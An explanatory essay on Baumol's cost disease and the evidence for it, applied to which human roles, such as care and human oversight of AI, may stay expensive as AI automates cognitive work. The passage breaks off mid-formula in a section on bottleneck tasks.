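# Which human roles stay costly when AI automates most cognitive labour

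## How rising productivity makes human services expensive

Cost disease, also called the Baumol effect, is the rise in the relative cost of services whose productivity grows slowly, caused by rising productivity and wages in the rest of the economy. It is named after the American economist William Baumol, who developed the idea with William Bowen while studying why theatres, orchestras and opera companies kept losing money. Baumol and Bowen (1966), in *Performing Arts*, traced the losses to the technology of live performance, in which the audience pays for the performer's labour itself. Their best-known example is a string quartet. Carmakers had been cutting the hours needed to build a car for decades, but a 45-minute piece by Schubert still took four players three hours of work between them. In a passage quoted in New Music USA's *New Music Economics (Part 2)*, Baumol and Bowen remark that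 nobody has managed to reduce that figure by much.

Concerts become more expensive when musicians' pay keeps up with wages in industries where productivity is rising. *Health Care as a Handicraft Industry* (Baumol 1995) reprints the original arithmetic. Suppose car workers produce 4 per cent more per hour each year and their wages rise 4 per cent to match. The labour cost of a car stays the same. If musicians' pay also rises 4 per cent a year but they play no more concerts than before, the labour cost of each concert rises 4 per cent a year, even though nobody is being greedy or wasteful.

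Artificial intelligence could raise productivity in much office and professional work, as happened in car manufacture in that example. If it does, the work that still takes human time should become expensive by comparison. The likely candidates are care, work that depends on trust in a particular person, and human oversight, which means people checking, approving, correcting or stopping what AI systems do. Whether they become expensive depends on the details of Baumol's argument, some of which were safe to assume in the 1960s but are much less safe now.

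### The two-sector model

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per hour of labour grows steadily, and a stagnant sector, where it grows slowly or not at all. He argued that the division comes from the role labour plays in each activity, not from historical accident. People who buy an air conditioner don't know or care how many hours of labour went into it, so the manufacturer can cut those hours without complaint. In teaching or live music, the customer is buying the labour itself, so a school that doubles its class sizes makes its product worse.

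Medicine, repair work and policing fall somewhere between those extremes, and Baumol later gave two reasons why it is hard to reduce the labour they need. The first is that cases differ, so a doctor has to find out what is wrong with each patient before treating anything. The second is that people judge quality by the attention they get, so they see a hurried examination as a worse one. AI that can handle each case individually weakens the first obstacle, which assembly lines could not overcome, but it does much less about the second, because patients still want a doctor's time.

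The algebra is short. Let the stagnant sector employ L₁ hours of labour and the progressive sector L₂, with a and b as constants and r as the growth rate of productivity in the progressive sector. Outputs at time t are

Y₁ = aL₁

Y₂ = bL₂e^(rt)

Both sectors pay the same hourly wage, and the wage grows in step with progressive productivity, so it equals We^(rt). Dividing each sector's wage bill by its output gives the cost of one unit:

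C₁ = We^(rt)/a

C₂ = W/b

The cost of the progressive good stays constant, while the cost of the stagnant service rises without limit. The ratio of the service's cost to the good's is (b/a)e^(rt). Wages and general inflation cancel out of this ratio, so the service's relative cost grows at rate r whatever happens to either, as long as both sectors pay the same wage.

Suppose an hour of labour initially produces either one music lesson or one shirt. If productivity in shirts grows 3 per cent a year for 50 years while a lesson still takes an hour, shirt output per hour rises by a factor of e^(0.03 × 50), or about 4.5. A lesson that used to cost as much as one shirt then costs as much as four and a half. A worker on the common wage still has to work an hour to buy a lesson, but only about 13 minutes to buy a shirt, down from an hour.

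At 10 per cent annual growth, the same rise takes 15 years. When growth is near zero, there is almost no cost disease. Baumol (2006), in *The Arts in the "New Economy"*, notes that before the eighteenth century productivity hardly grew in any activity, so the gaps between activities mattered little. Cost disease is a side effect of getting richer, so an AI boom that made people richer faster would also raise the relative cost of human services faster.

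### Why society can afford more

Society as a whole can have more of a service even after its price quadruples, although people usually expect to have to make do with less. If the economy in the example has 100 workers, half giving lessons and half making shirts, it starts with 50 of each. Fifty years later, if nobody has changed jobs, it has 50 lessons and 224 shirts. If ten workers then move from shirts to lessons, it has 60 lessons and 179 shirts, more of both than it began with. Baumol credits the economist David Bradford with the observation that this is close to a tautology, because when productivity rises in almost every sector and falls in none, people can have more of everything by shifting some labour towards the sectors where it grows slowest.

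The division of spending has to change. Baumol projected United States spending from 1990, when health care took about 12 per cent of national output and education a little under 7. If their relative prices kept rising at the same rate and the country kept buying them in the same proportion to everything else, health care would take more than 35 per cent of output by 2040 and education nearly 30. With productivity growing 2 per cent a year, Americans would still have far more health care, education and every other good. Baumol put the increase at more than 3.5 times. Two per cent compounded over fifty years gives about 2.7, but his argument still holds. He compared the situation to a car whose steering wheel gets more expensive every year while the car as a whole gets cheaper, so buyers can still afford the steering wheel.

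He feared that governments would conclude that about hospitals and schools, cut them back, and leave people with plenty of goods and poor services. He called this mistake a fiscal illusion.

Baumol's later writing contains a qualification that deserves more weight than he gave it. In his 2012 book on the subject, in passages collected in Eastman School of Music's *Baumol's common cold*, he claims only that consumers "as a group" will always be able to pay, so a particular household may not be able to. If teachers' pay has risen four and a half times in terms of shirts and a certain buyer's pay has only doubled, that buyer now has to work more than two hours to pay for an hour's lesson. *The Cost Disease*, on the health economics blog The Incidental Economist, explains that the optimistic conclusion depends on employers passing on productivity gains as higher wages or lower prices. Lower prices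 help everyone who buys shirts, but they do not help someone whose wage has fallen behind the music teacher's to buy a lesson.

### Whether workers move in or the service shrinks

Society may not buy more lessons even if it can afford them. That depends on how people respond when lessons become more expensive relative to other things. Economists usually measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, which is how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. For a buyer choosing between lessons and shirts, an elasticity of 0.5 means that when the price of lessons rises by 1 per cent relative to shirts, the ratio of lessons to shirts bought falls by about 0.5 per cent. When the elasticity is below one, an abundance of one thing cannot replace the other, so no number of shirts can make up for having no lessons. Economists apply the same measure to the inputs and tasks that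 go into producing something.

The same 100 workers, after the same 50 years, end up in very different places depending on this single number.

| Elasticity of substitution | Lessons | Shirts | Share of spending on lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 0 (always bought in equal numbers) | 82 | 82 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 68 | 144 | 68% |
| 1 | 50 | 224 | 50% |
| 2 | 18 | 366 | 18% |

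When the elasticity is below one, demand holds up and workers move into the service. In the row where people insist on equal numbers, four-fifths of the workforce ends up giving lessons, and the share keeps rising towards 100 per cent. Growth falls from 1.5 per cent a year at the start to a little over half a per cent after fifty years, because most workers are now in the part of the economy that does not improve. Coey (2025), in an essay that applies the model to AI, warns against too gloomy a reading. Measured growth fades because the automated good has become so cheap that it hardly counts in total spending, and people in that economy may be enormously better off than their grandparents. *A toy model of Baumol's cost disease*, a post on the blog Soft Machines, describes the same effect, in which goods become nearly free and people have as many as they like, but goods contribute almost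 nothing to measured output.

If buyers' price elasticity is above one, the service shrinks. At exactly one, the two forces cancel and the workforce stays the same size. Baumol used this middle case to argue that the output of stagnant services tends "to decline and perhaps, ultimately, to vanish", but his algebra shows only that lessons fall as a share of total output, while the number of lessons stays at 50.

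The table shows only the price effect, the change in spending caused by relative prices. Spending also changes as people get richer, which is the income effect. If richer people want proportionately more lessons, workers move into teaching even at an elasticity of one. Baumol thought both effects favoured higher education, since families wanted more of it as they prospered and kept paying as fees rose. Neither effect favoured large stately houses, which took so much labour to run that even the wealthy gave them up. Handmade furniture and made-to-measure clothes survived as luxuries, amateurs took over much of pottery and woodwork, and theatres came to rely on donors.

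These elasticities can change. Baumol conceded in 1967 that recordings and broadcasting had produced close substitutes for live performance, greatly raising productivity. Coey builds on this point, arguing that as a service gets more expensive, inventors can earn more by finding a cheap substitute that is nearly as good. Most listeners are satisfied with a quartet on a loudspeaker, though some find it a poor replacement for a live one. If AI tutors or AI companions prove good enough for most people, the services they replace will move down the table.

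### What the model takes for granted

Three of Baumol's assumptions were reasonable for an economy of car factories and concert halls, and AI puts each of them under strain.

The assumption of a common wage causes the least trouble when taken loosely. IPPR, a British think tank, argues in an article on Scotland's public services that pay need not be equal across sectors, as long as a rise in one puts upward pressure on pay in the other. Baumol had made the same allowance. If car workers' pay rises 4 per cent a year and musicians' only 2, a concert still costs 2 per cent more each year, so the cost disease is slower but just as persistent. The assumption is harder to sustain if wages in the progressive sector, where productivity rises quickly, stagnate or fall and so stop pushing up pay elsewhere.

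Rising wages elsewhere pull up pay in the stagnant sector because workers can change jobs. Peter Albin, an economist who reviewed *Performing Arts* when it came out, explained that as wages rise elsewhere, people will give up on careers in music unless musicians' pay keeps up to some extent. Orchestras raise pay because their players could leave, so players with no better options lose that bargaining power. If workers from a shrinking industry look for jobs in the stagnant sector, the same mobility holds pay there down.

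Baumol's argument also assumes that labour is scarce in the progressive sector. He built this into his equations, in which both sectors use only labour. He set all other costs aside for convenience and admitted that doing so was "patently unrealistic". Wages rise in his car industry because a company that wants to make more cars still needs workers, each of whom now produces more and can bargain for a share of the gain. A company whose factory needs no workers doesn't compete for them, and its output per hour of labour is undefined. Its cars would go on getting cheaper, but car workers' wages would no longer pull up musicians' pay, which would depend on the supply of musicians and the demand for them. Musicians' pay might rise, because people who spend little on cars have money left for concerts, or it might fall, if many former car workers became musicians.

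The labour share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work, rather than to the owners of capital such as machines, buildings and software. Baumol's model assumes a labour share of 100 per cent, so every gain in productivity reaches workers, and the only open question is how they will divide their spending. In an economy where AI systems produce most of the output, the owners of those systems may collect most of the income. Society as a whole could still afford every nurse and teacher it wanted, but who could buy their services would depend on how that income was distributed.

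### Three meanings of "costly"

The prediction that human work will become costly can mean different things, and in the model it can easily be true in one sense and false in another.

A role can be costly because the person in it earns a high hourly wage. It can also be costly because its product is expensive relative to machine-made goods, like the lesson that trades for four and a half shirts, or because it takes a large share of total spending, as health care and education do in Baumol's projection for 2040.

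In the row of the table with an elasticity of one, the relative price of lessons has more than quadrupled, but teachers earn the same as shirt-makers and lessons still take half of all spending. Lessons there are costly only in relative price. By contrast, a singer whose recordings sell in the millions has very high earnings per hour of work, while the price per listener is close to zero. A service can also take a large share of spending without high wages or a steep rise in price, if people buy a great many hours of it from ordinarily paid workers.

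Different people care about different measures of cost. Someone choosing a career cares about the wage, while a hospital administrator or finance minister cares about the share of the budget. A company deciding whether to have a person check each piece of an AI system's work will mostly notice the relative price, because it compares an hour of the person's time with machine output that cost a few pence. The company may find human checking very expensive per item even though it pays its checkers modestly and spends little on them in total.

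### Two scenarios

Automation seldom takes over a whole job, so economists tend to analyse it by task. A task is a single piece of work that goes into producing something, such as reading a scan, telling a patient what it shows, or signing the report, and a job is a bundle of tasks. When machines take over some tasks and make them cheaper, the remaining tasks account for more of the total cost. An industry with fast-improving technology can therefore end up with costs that rise like those of an industry with little productivity growth. Baumol noticed this in television, where broadcasting technology improved very fast but costs rose about as quickly as those of live performance. Suppose transmission accounts for 80 of every 100 pounds that a programme costs, and performers for the other 20. If the cost of transmission halves four times, it falls to 5 pounds. Even with no pay rise, the performers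 then account for 20 of every 25 pounds, and from then on the cost of the programme depends mostly on their pay.

Baumol's model applies fairly directly to partial automation, where AI does most cognitive tasks and people do the rest. The automated tasks are the progressive sector and the human tasks are the stagnant sector. The elasticity of substitution between them determines whether the human tasks grow or shrink in importance. Where it is low, a remaining human task can become a bottleneck, a task whose shortage limits total output however cheap the others become. Automating nearly every task raises further questions about growth, but people in such an economy still have work that the automated tasks depend on.

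Late 2026 looks something like this. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents at OpenAI finished 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and failed three-quarters of the hardest coding tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found models still improving exponentially at some tasks but weaker at work that calls for judgement. When METR had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

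Under full automation, AI can do every task, including those that need judgement, at least as well as a person. No human work would then be a technical bottleneck, and labour would no longer be scarce in the sense that Baumol's model needs. People could still be paid for work that machines can do, because some customers want a person or a law requires one. For all other work, an employer would have no reason to pay a worker more than the price of the compute (the computing capacity that runs AI systems) needed to do the same job.

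## What the evidence on the cost disease shows

Economists have tested Baumol's argument on decades of industry data from the United States and Europe. His predictions about prices have been largely accurate, those about spending and growth less so. Economists still disagree about how much of the rise in American school and hospital costs his mechanism explains.

### American industry, 1948 to 2001

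In *Baumol's Diseases* (2006), the Yale economist William Nordhaus tested the predictions of the cost disease separately, using data on American industries from 1948 to 2001. He had figures for 67 detailed industries but thought output was well measured in only 28 of them, mostly in manufacturing. He compared each industry's productivity growth with the growth of its prices, output, employment and wages. Each comparison yields a coefficient, which for prices is how many percentage points faster or slower they grow when productivity grows one point faster.

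In Baumol's model, if productivity grows one percentage point a year faster in one industry than in another, its relative price falls by one percentage point a year. Nordhaus estimated that the fall was only slightly smaller on average, and concluded that "consumers capture virtually all the gains from technological change".

Nordhaus's findings contradicted another of Baumol's assumptions, that people would keep buying necessities such as schooling and health care in fixed proportion to goods, however far their prices moved apart. An extra percentage point of productivity growth in an industry was associated with about 0.7 points more growth in real output (output adjusted for price changes) and about 0.3 points less growth in employment. Stagnant industries therefore gained jobs and, more weakly, a larger share of spending, while their share of real output shrank.

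If those figures reflect how buyers respond to prices, they suggest an elasticity of substitution of about 0.7. This estimate is rough because rising incomes also affected spending. In the earlier example of lessons and shirts, an elasticity of 0.7 would raise lessons from half of all spending to 61 per cent after fifty years, compared with 82 per cent if people kept buying equal numbers of both.

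Wages grew at much the same rate across industries, regardless of each industry's productivity growth. An extra percentage point of productivity growth raised an industry's wage growth by only about 0.04 points. This fits Baumol's assumption of a common wage.

To measure the drag on growth, Nordhaus recalculated overall productivity growth with each industry's share of the economy held at its level in a chosen year. If productivity grows 3 per cent a year in one of two sectors and not at all in the other, overall growth is 1.8 per cent when the improving sector makes up 60 per cent of the economy and 1.2 per cent when it makes up 40 per cent. Nordhaus found that growth was lower with the shares of later years. He put the loss at slightly more than half a percentage point a year, which compounds to about 30 per cent over 53 years.

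### Switzerland and the rest of Europe

*'Baumol's Diseases'* (Hartwig, 2010) ran the same tests on 42 Swiss industries between 1991 and 2007. Prices again rose faster where productivity grew more slowly, but the coefficient was about a fifth as large as in the United States. Because the fast-improving Swiss industries cut their relative prices so little, they gained a larger share of spending as well as of real output, the opposite of what Baumol predicted. The Swiss data showed no growth disease either. Growth averaged 1.22 per cent a year with industry shares fixed at their 1990 levels, and 1.62 per cent with 2007 shares.

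Swiss customers evidently didn't get most of the productivity gains, and wages barely responded. Hartwig thought the owners of firms probably benefited most, although it puzzled him that the share of wages in Swiss national income rose over the same period. His result matters for AI because Baumol's prediction about relative prices depends on competition forcing firms to pass their savings on to customers. If a few AI companies can keep their prices high, human services will be less expensive relative to AI than the model predicts, and the companies will keep the difference as profit.

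*Productivity growth in Europe* (Hennessy, Lawless and O'Connor, 2026), a working paper from Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute, covers 16 sectors in 16 countries from 1995 to 2020. The table shows its estimates, which are based on output per hour, beside the other two sets.

| Change in growth for each extra point of productivity growth | Nordhaus, United States | Hartwig, Switzerland | Hennessy and colleagues, Europe |
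|---|---|---|---|
| Prices | nearly −1 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Real output | +0.7 | +0.65 | +0.5 |
| Spending | slightly negative | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Employment or hours | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Wages | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.02 |

Spending is price times quantity, so the estimates for prices and output in the first two rows should add up to the estimate for spending in the third. They do for Switzerland, but the European ones add up to only about half the reported spending figure, so the sign of that figure is more trustworthy than its size.

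Hennessy and colleagues concluded that the cost disease had not so far been a substantial drag on productivity growth in Europe. They found that productivity would have grown about as fast as it did if each sector's share had stayed at its 1995 level. They also describe the drag Nordhaus found in the United States as mild, but twice give it as 0.05 percentage points a year, a tenth of his own figure.

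Their data were unlikely to show a drag, because the shares of most sectors hardly moved in those 25 years. By contrast, Duernecker, an economist at Goethe University Frankfurt, starts in the 1970s and finds that the move into services strongly reduced productivity growth in most European countries. He expects this to continue in Europe, because it has greatly expanded the kinds of services whose productivity stagnates, but he expects the effect in the United States to fade quickly. The drag seems to appear when workers and spending move into stagnant services, which happens far more in some decades than in others.

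### American schools and hospitals

American public schools spent $2,311 per pupil in 1950 and $12,673 in 2013, both in 2015 dollars. Health spending per person rose almost ninefold after inflation between 1960 and 2016. Helland and Tabarrok (2019), in *Why Are the Prices So Damn High?*, concluded that the cost disease was the best explanation for both. They first examined popular explanations. Administration stayed at about 16 per cent of spending at public colleges from 1980 to 2014, so it could not have driven the increase there. Malpractice payments came to only about 0.12 per cent of health spending.

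Staff had become much more expensive. Spending on instruction per teacher, about 90 per cent of which is pay and benefits, rose from $33,875 in 1950 to $88,626 in 2013. Schools also increased their staff from 10.0 per 100 pupils in 1980 to 12.5 in 2007. The real incomes of doctors and nurses tripled after 1960 while their numbers per head of population more than doubled, so the country's bill for each profession rose at least sixfold.

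Hiring accounts for a lot of the increase in the wage bill, though Helland and Tabarrok treat the extra staff as secondary. When pay triples and staff numbers double, about three-fifths of the proportional growth in the bill comes from pay and two-fifths from staff numbers. The split is nearly the same in the school figures for 1950 to 2013.

Helland and Tabarrok count the extra hiring as evidence for Baumol's cost disease. If waste had raised the price of schooling, people would have bought less of it. The cost disease comes with rising incomes, so people can pay more and still buy more. They contrast this with underground railways, which cost 2 to 10 times as much to build in New York and Los Angeles as in other rich countries. They blame union contracts and a legal system with many opportunities to block construction. Americans have responded to the high cost by making do with old tunnels.

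They also repeated Nordhaus's price test on 139 industries between 1987 and 2016 and found the same pattern. Prices rose fastest in industries that had both the slowest productivity growth and the most college graduates. Growth in federal regulation, which they measured from the text of the regulations, had little connection with price rises.

### Objections to the American case

Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Tabarrok's, accepts the facts but not the interpretation. He argues on Econlib that public money has greatly inflated demand for education and health care, and that prices could easily fall by half or more if customers paid the full bill. By Caplan's account, Tabarrok answered that health prices had not risen much faster after the government introduced Medicare, its insurance scheme for older Americans. Caplan replied that price growth would have slowed without Medicare. Neither can observe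 what would have happened without it, so the data do not settle this part of the dispute.

Caplan's argument about regulation is stronger. Helland and Tabarrok reason that regulation can't explain rising prices unless regulation is rising too. Caplan imagines a 1960 law that caps rents at $500 a month, far above what anyone pays. The law has no effect for years, but once market rents reach the cap, it causes a housing shortage without ever having changed. Licensing might work the same way in medicine. As doctors become more expensive, patients would turn to nurses if the law let them.

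One of Caplan's readers summarised Tabarrok's response as saying that he was working from data and Caplan was not. Another reader made the better argument that switching from doctors to nurses saves money once, after which nurses' pay keeps rising. Letting nurses do more would therefore lower the bill without much changing how fast it grows. Allowing a substitute that improves every year would also slow that growth. AI could be such a substitute, so a fixed rule against it would become more expensive over time.

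The economist Arnold Kling, in *Tabarrok and the Baumol effect, reconsidered*, suspects that much of the rise in costs comes from governments subsidising demand while restricting supply. He admits that this doesn't explain why vets' prices, which governments don't subsidise, have risen even faster than doctors', or why health spending has grown at similar rates in most developed countries. But he points out that a pure cost disease should raise pay in every job with slow productivity growth, including hairdressing and waiting tables, and it hasn't.

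Helland and Tabarrok's own figures support Kling, showing essentially no rise in the real incomes of barbers and bus drivers since 1960. They explain that bus companies hire unskilled workers, whose value elsewhere in the economy has not kept up, whereas hospitals and schools hire graduates, whose value has risen. Kling objects that this explanation adds a growing premium for skill to Baumol's theory, and that licensing may help to sustain that premium. His objection holds, because since 1960 it is mainly skilled work that has become expensive, and many people doing slow-changing work for low pay have gained little.

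Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, found the case "pretty convincing" but had trouble matching it to the wage data. Official tables showed teachers' salaries only 6 per cent higher than in 1970, while spending per pupil had more than doubled. Factory workers' real wages had not risen for most of the period, so it was unclear what could have pulled teachers' pay up. Other sources showed doctors' pay rising by about 50 per cent or almost not at all, rather than tripling.

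Parts of Helland and Tabarrok's book help explain this gap. Their figure per teacher includes benefits, and it grew fastest by far before 1970, when productivity was also growing fastest. But Alexander had already looked at benefits and thought they explained only part of the gap.

He also noted that the average man had to work five months to earn a year's private college tuition in 1971 and fourteen months in 2016. The cost disease, by contrast, should leave people able to afford at least as much as before. Colleges now discount their advertised fees heavily for poorer students, which explains some of the increase. At public colleges, students' share of the cost rose from about half in 2000 to nearly three-quarters in 2015, while the total cost also rose.

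Despite these objections, the cost disease explains why services that depend on graduates became expensive relative to goods, especially between 1950 and 1970. It explains much less of the changes in school budgets after 1970, when extra staff and benefits mattered more. It also does not explain why the United States pays more for health care than other rich countries.

### Higher prices or higher incomes

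Rising productivity makes services relatively expensive and makes people richer at the same time, so it is hard to tell which of the two moves spending towards services. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021), in *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, separated them with a demand system, a set of equations for how households divide their spending. For services (s) and goods (g), it comes down to

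log(spending on s / spending on g) = (1 − σ) log(price of s / price of g) + (εₛ − ε_g) log C + constant

σ is the elasticity of substitution, and the term containing it is the price effect. C is the household's real consumption, or roughly its standard of living. The two ε values measure how strongly demand for services and for goods grows as C rises, so the term containing them is the income effect. In simpler models the ε values are equal, so getting richer doesn't change how people divide their spending.

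In the earlier example, with σ at 0.5, the price effect alone raised the share of spending on lessons from 50 to 68 per cent. If people also become twice as rich, and εₛ exceeds ε_g by one, the ratio of spending on lessons to spending on shirts doubles again, and the share spent on lessons reaches 81 per cent.

Economists can estimate price and income effects separately because prices and incomes do not always move together. For example, two households in the same city face similar prices but may have very different incomes. Comin and colleagues used household data from the United States and India, and post-war records from 39 countries, and found that income effects account for most of the shift between sectors within countries.

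Whether income or price effects matter more in the shift toward services depends on how services are defined. *Two Perspectives on Preferences and Structural Transformation*, a study of the post-war United States in the *American Economic Review*, compares two definitions. The first sorts spending by what households buy, so a restaurant bill counts entirely as services. The second sorts it by which industries did the work, so part of the bill counts as farming and food manufacture. Income effects dominate under the first definition, and price effects matter more under the second. Households buy care for themselves, while companies buy human oversight of AI as an input to other products, so price effects will probably matter more for oversight than for care.

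Health care does not fit the income explanation well. A study that Helland and Tabarrok cite found that when oil booms raised incomes in parts of the United States, health spending rose by a smaller percentage than incomes. Rising incomes may increase the share of spending that goes to services as a whole without increasing it for each service. *Welfare and Output with Income Effects and Taste Shocks* calculates that if income effects cause the shift towards services, it matters about twice as much for people's welfare as the usual measures of the cost disease imply.

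### Why service productivity is hard to measure

A count of heart operations misses improvements in quality, such as patients recovering faster in 2018 than in 1990. If the price index misses them too, it records too much inflation. Productivity growth then looks too low, because statisticians usually calculate real output by dividing revenue by that index. This error produces the pattern Nordhaus was looking for, higher measured prices alongside lower measured productivity, so he and Hartwig ran separate tests on industries with well-measured output. Hartwig's price coefficients stayed negative in those industries, though one of the three was too imprecise to rule out zero.

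State schools and public hospitals often charge no price, so statistical offices have traditionally valued their output at what it cost to produce. By that method, productivity can't rise. Hartwig also notes that American statisticians adjust prices for quality far more than Swiss ones do. He doubts that this explains the gap between his results and Nordhaus's, because it should also have affected the estimates for real output, which nearly match.

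Helland and Tabarrok argue that measurement errors can't be large enough to overturn the pattern. By their figures, output per hour in manufacturing grew six times as much as in health, education and government services between 1950 and 2010. Better measurement would probably not change much for schools, since 17-year-olds' maths scores hardly moved while spending per pupil doubled, but medicine is more doubtful. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* reports a poll of American economists after Baumol's death, in which 59 per cent agreed that rising productivity in manufacturing makes labour-intensive services more expensive. The Harvard health economist David Cutler answered "uncertain" because health care has a lot of technological change.

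Some services are not stagnant. In Switzerland, output per worker in communications grew 11.2 per cent a year between 1997 and 2007, while prices fell 5.3 per cent a year. A stagnant service can become progressive if its provider finds a way to give customers what they want without depending on the hours of the person who used to supply it.

Virginia Tech, a large public university, did this with introductory mathematics by replacing lectures with a computer laboratory in a former discount department store. There, 8,000 students a year work through lessons at their own pace, at any hour. Four instructors, none of them professors, run seven courses with between 200 and 2,000 students each. A student who needs help puts a red cup on the monitor, and an instructor comes over. Pass rates rose after the change, according to Helland and Tabarrok.

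The university still used human labour, but only when a student was stuck. Introductory maths suits this approach because students can tell from the exercises whether they have understood, and the university can tell from the exams. Few people who hire a carer or consult a therapist could check the result so easily.

### From past automation to AI

The price pattern appears in all of these data sets, from 1948 to 2020, though its size varies widely. This is good evidence that under partial automation, while firms still need workers, tasks that machines do not speed up will become more expensive relative to those they do. How much more expensive depends on whether firms pass on their savings.

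The same studies provide almost no evidence about wages in general, because most of their regressions compare industries with one another in the same period and remove whatever affects all industries at once. If AI lowered pay by a fifth across the whole economy, these tests would not detect it. A nurse could earn less than before and still become more expensive relative to software.

Wages moved together across industries when firms with fast-growing productivity still competed for staff. In the Chicago poll, Nordhaus disagreed with the statement that manufacturing productivity raises the cost of services, saying that it "could go either way depending upon labor demand". The pattern he found in relative prices from 1948 to 2001 could continue as long as that demand lasts. Helland and Tabarrok expect the effect to weaken as machines become better substitutes for people.

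AI may also reverse the trend that Kling picked out. Since 1960, hospitals and schools have had to compete for graduates with other industries whose demand for them kept rising. Helland and Tabarrok argue that training more programmers and engineers would make medical care cheaper, because all skilled workers ultimately belong to roughly the same market. By that reasoning, programmers and engineers who lost their jobs to AI would also lower the price of care, at least once they had retrained.

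## How the last human tasks limit output

People have about 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s, but they are not 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) attributes this gap to the work that computers leave to people. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Jones calls such steps weak links, or bottlenecks, and they can hold back the rest of the work.

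### Two tasks

Suppose a product needs two equally important tasks, and a machine does one while people do the other. Let M be the machine's output, H the people's output and σ the elasticity of substitution between the tasks. Total output is

Y = [½M^((σ−1)/σ) + ½H^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to

Y = 2 / (1/M + 1/H)

If M and H both start at 1, output is 1 and each task earns half the income. If a better machine raises M to 10 while H stays at 1, output rises to 2/(0.1 + 1), or about 1.8. The human task's share of income equals its share of the denominator, 1/1.1, or about 91 per cent. As M grows without limit, 1/M approaches zero, so output approaches only double its starting level and the human task's share of income approaches 100 per cent.

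When M rises to 10, people's income more than triples, from 0.5 to 1.65, although they work as before. The machine's owner sells ten times as much but earns a third of the previous income, because the unit price falls by 97 per cent.

Output has a ceiling only when the elasticity is below one.

| Elasticity between the tasks | Output when the machine makes ten times as much | Human share of income | Output when the machine makes an unlimited amount |
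|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 99.5% | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 91% | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 50% | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | 24% | no limit |

These figures leave out the worker who did the machine's task before. Suppose one worker did each task at the start, and the displaced worker can do the other job equally well. With an elasticity of 0.5, M at 10 and both workers on the human task, output reaches 3.3 and each worker earns 1.39, compared with 1.65 for a lone worker and 0.5 for each worker at the start. If the displaced worker can't do the remaining task, output stays at 1.8 and that worker earns nothing. Workers on a bottleneck task therefore earn the most when few other people can do it.

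### If automation had stopped in 1950

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) measures how much these limits have mattered in the past by fitting a model with many tasks to American data, with the elasticity of substitution between tasks set at 0.3. Firms in the model give a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes cheaper than a person. The two cost the same at the moment of switching, so the savings come only afterwards, as the machine improves much faster than a person would have.

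Jones and Tonetti break down productivity growth, meaning the growth in output that extra hours and extra machines do not explain, as

productivity growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (machine improvement − human improvement)

The baseline covers people getting better at tasks without machines, together with all other sources of growth. For American private business from 1950 to 2023, Jones and Tonetti put it at −0.1 per cent a year or less. Capital received 35 per cent of income on average, and machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Multiplying those two figures and adding the baseline gives about 1.2 per cent a year, which matches productivity growth over the period. To show why the baseline could be near zero, Jones and Tonetti suggest that a graduate today would probably be little better than one in 1950 at inverting a matrix without a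 computer.

In the two-task example, the machine's share of income fell from 50 to 9 per cent as the machine improved. Machines' share would also fall in an economy that kept improving them but never gave them new tasks. Jones and Tonetti calculated what would have happened if the set of automated tasks had been frozen in 1950 while machines improved at their historical pace. By 2023, capital's share of income would have been almost nothing, instead of 42 per cent, and productivity growth since 1950 would have been 87 per cent lower. In calculations over a shorter period, with automation frozen in 1987, retail and software lose half of their productivity growth, and computer manufacturing loses a fifth.

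Computers' share of income supports the assumption of a low elasticity. In American private business, that share rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0 per cent, even though firms were using vastly more computing power. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their income on it as it got cheaper.

### An automation rate estimated by ChatGPT

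Official statistics supply nearly everything in this calculation except the share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate that share. They had it list 100 or more essential tasks for each industry, all of which people could do in principle, and then estimate how far machines had taken over each task in each decade. Averaging the answers, they put the automated share of tasks in private business at 33 per cent in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023.

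ChatGPT's estimates are weak evidence for a number that matters so much. Jones and Tonetti have not yet repeated the exercise enough times to give a margin of error. In the instructions they print for the car industry, they still ask ChatGPT to take into account the fraction of *farms* that had automated each task. In their January 2026 draft, they called the ChatGPT estimate the key "weak link" in their results. They found in that draft that freezing automation in 1950 would have removed essentially all later growth, but in the March version they put the loss at 87 per cent.

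The results depend heavily on the estimated automation rate. As machines take over tasks, the same workers concentrate on fewer of them, which raises measured output per worker. In the model this effect equals the automation rate divided by (1 − σ), which is 0.7. ChatGPT's answers imply that machines took over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, which would add 2.4 points of growth. Labour productivity, adjusted for labour's share of income, grew 2.3 per cent a year, so automation explains all of that growth and leaves none to attribute to people getting better at their work. If the true automation rate was half as high, it explains only 1.2 points. The baseline growth from people improving at their work then rises to 1.1 per cent a year, the advantage of machines over people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and freezing automation would have reduced output very little.

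The assumed elasticity matters less, but it still affects the result. The lost growth is 57 per cent at an elasticity of 0.1 and 134 per cent at 0.5, where productivity would have fallen. The 87 per cent figure is best read as what the model implies if ChatGPT's history of automation is about right.

### Unlimited software

The model also gives a simple formula for the gain from doing some tasks infinitely well. If those tasks account for a share s of national income, output is multiplied by

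(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

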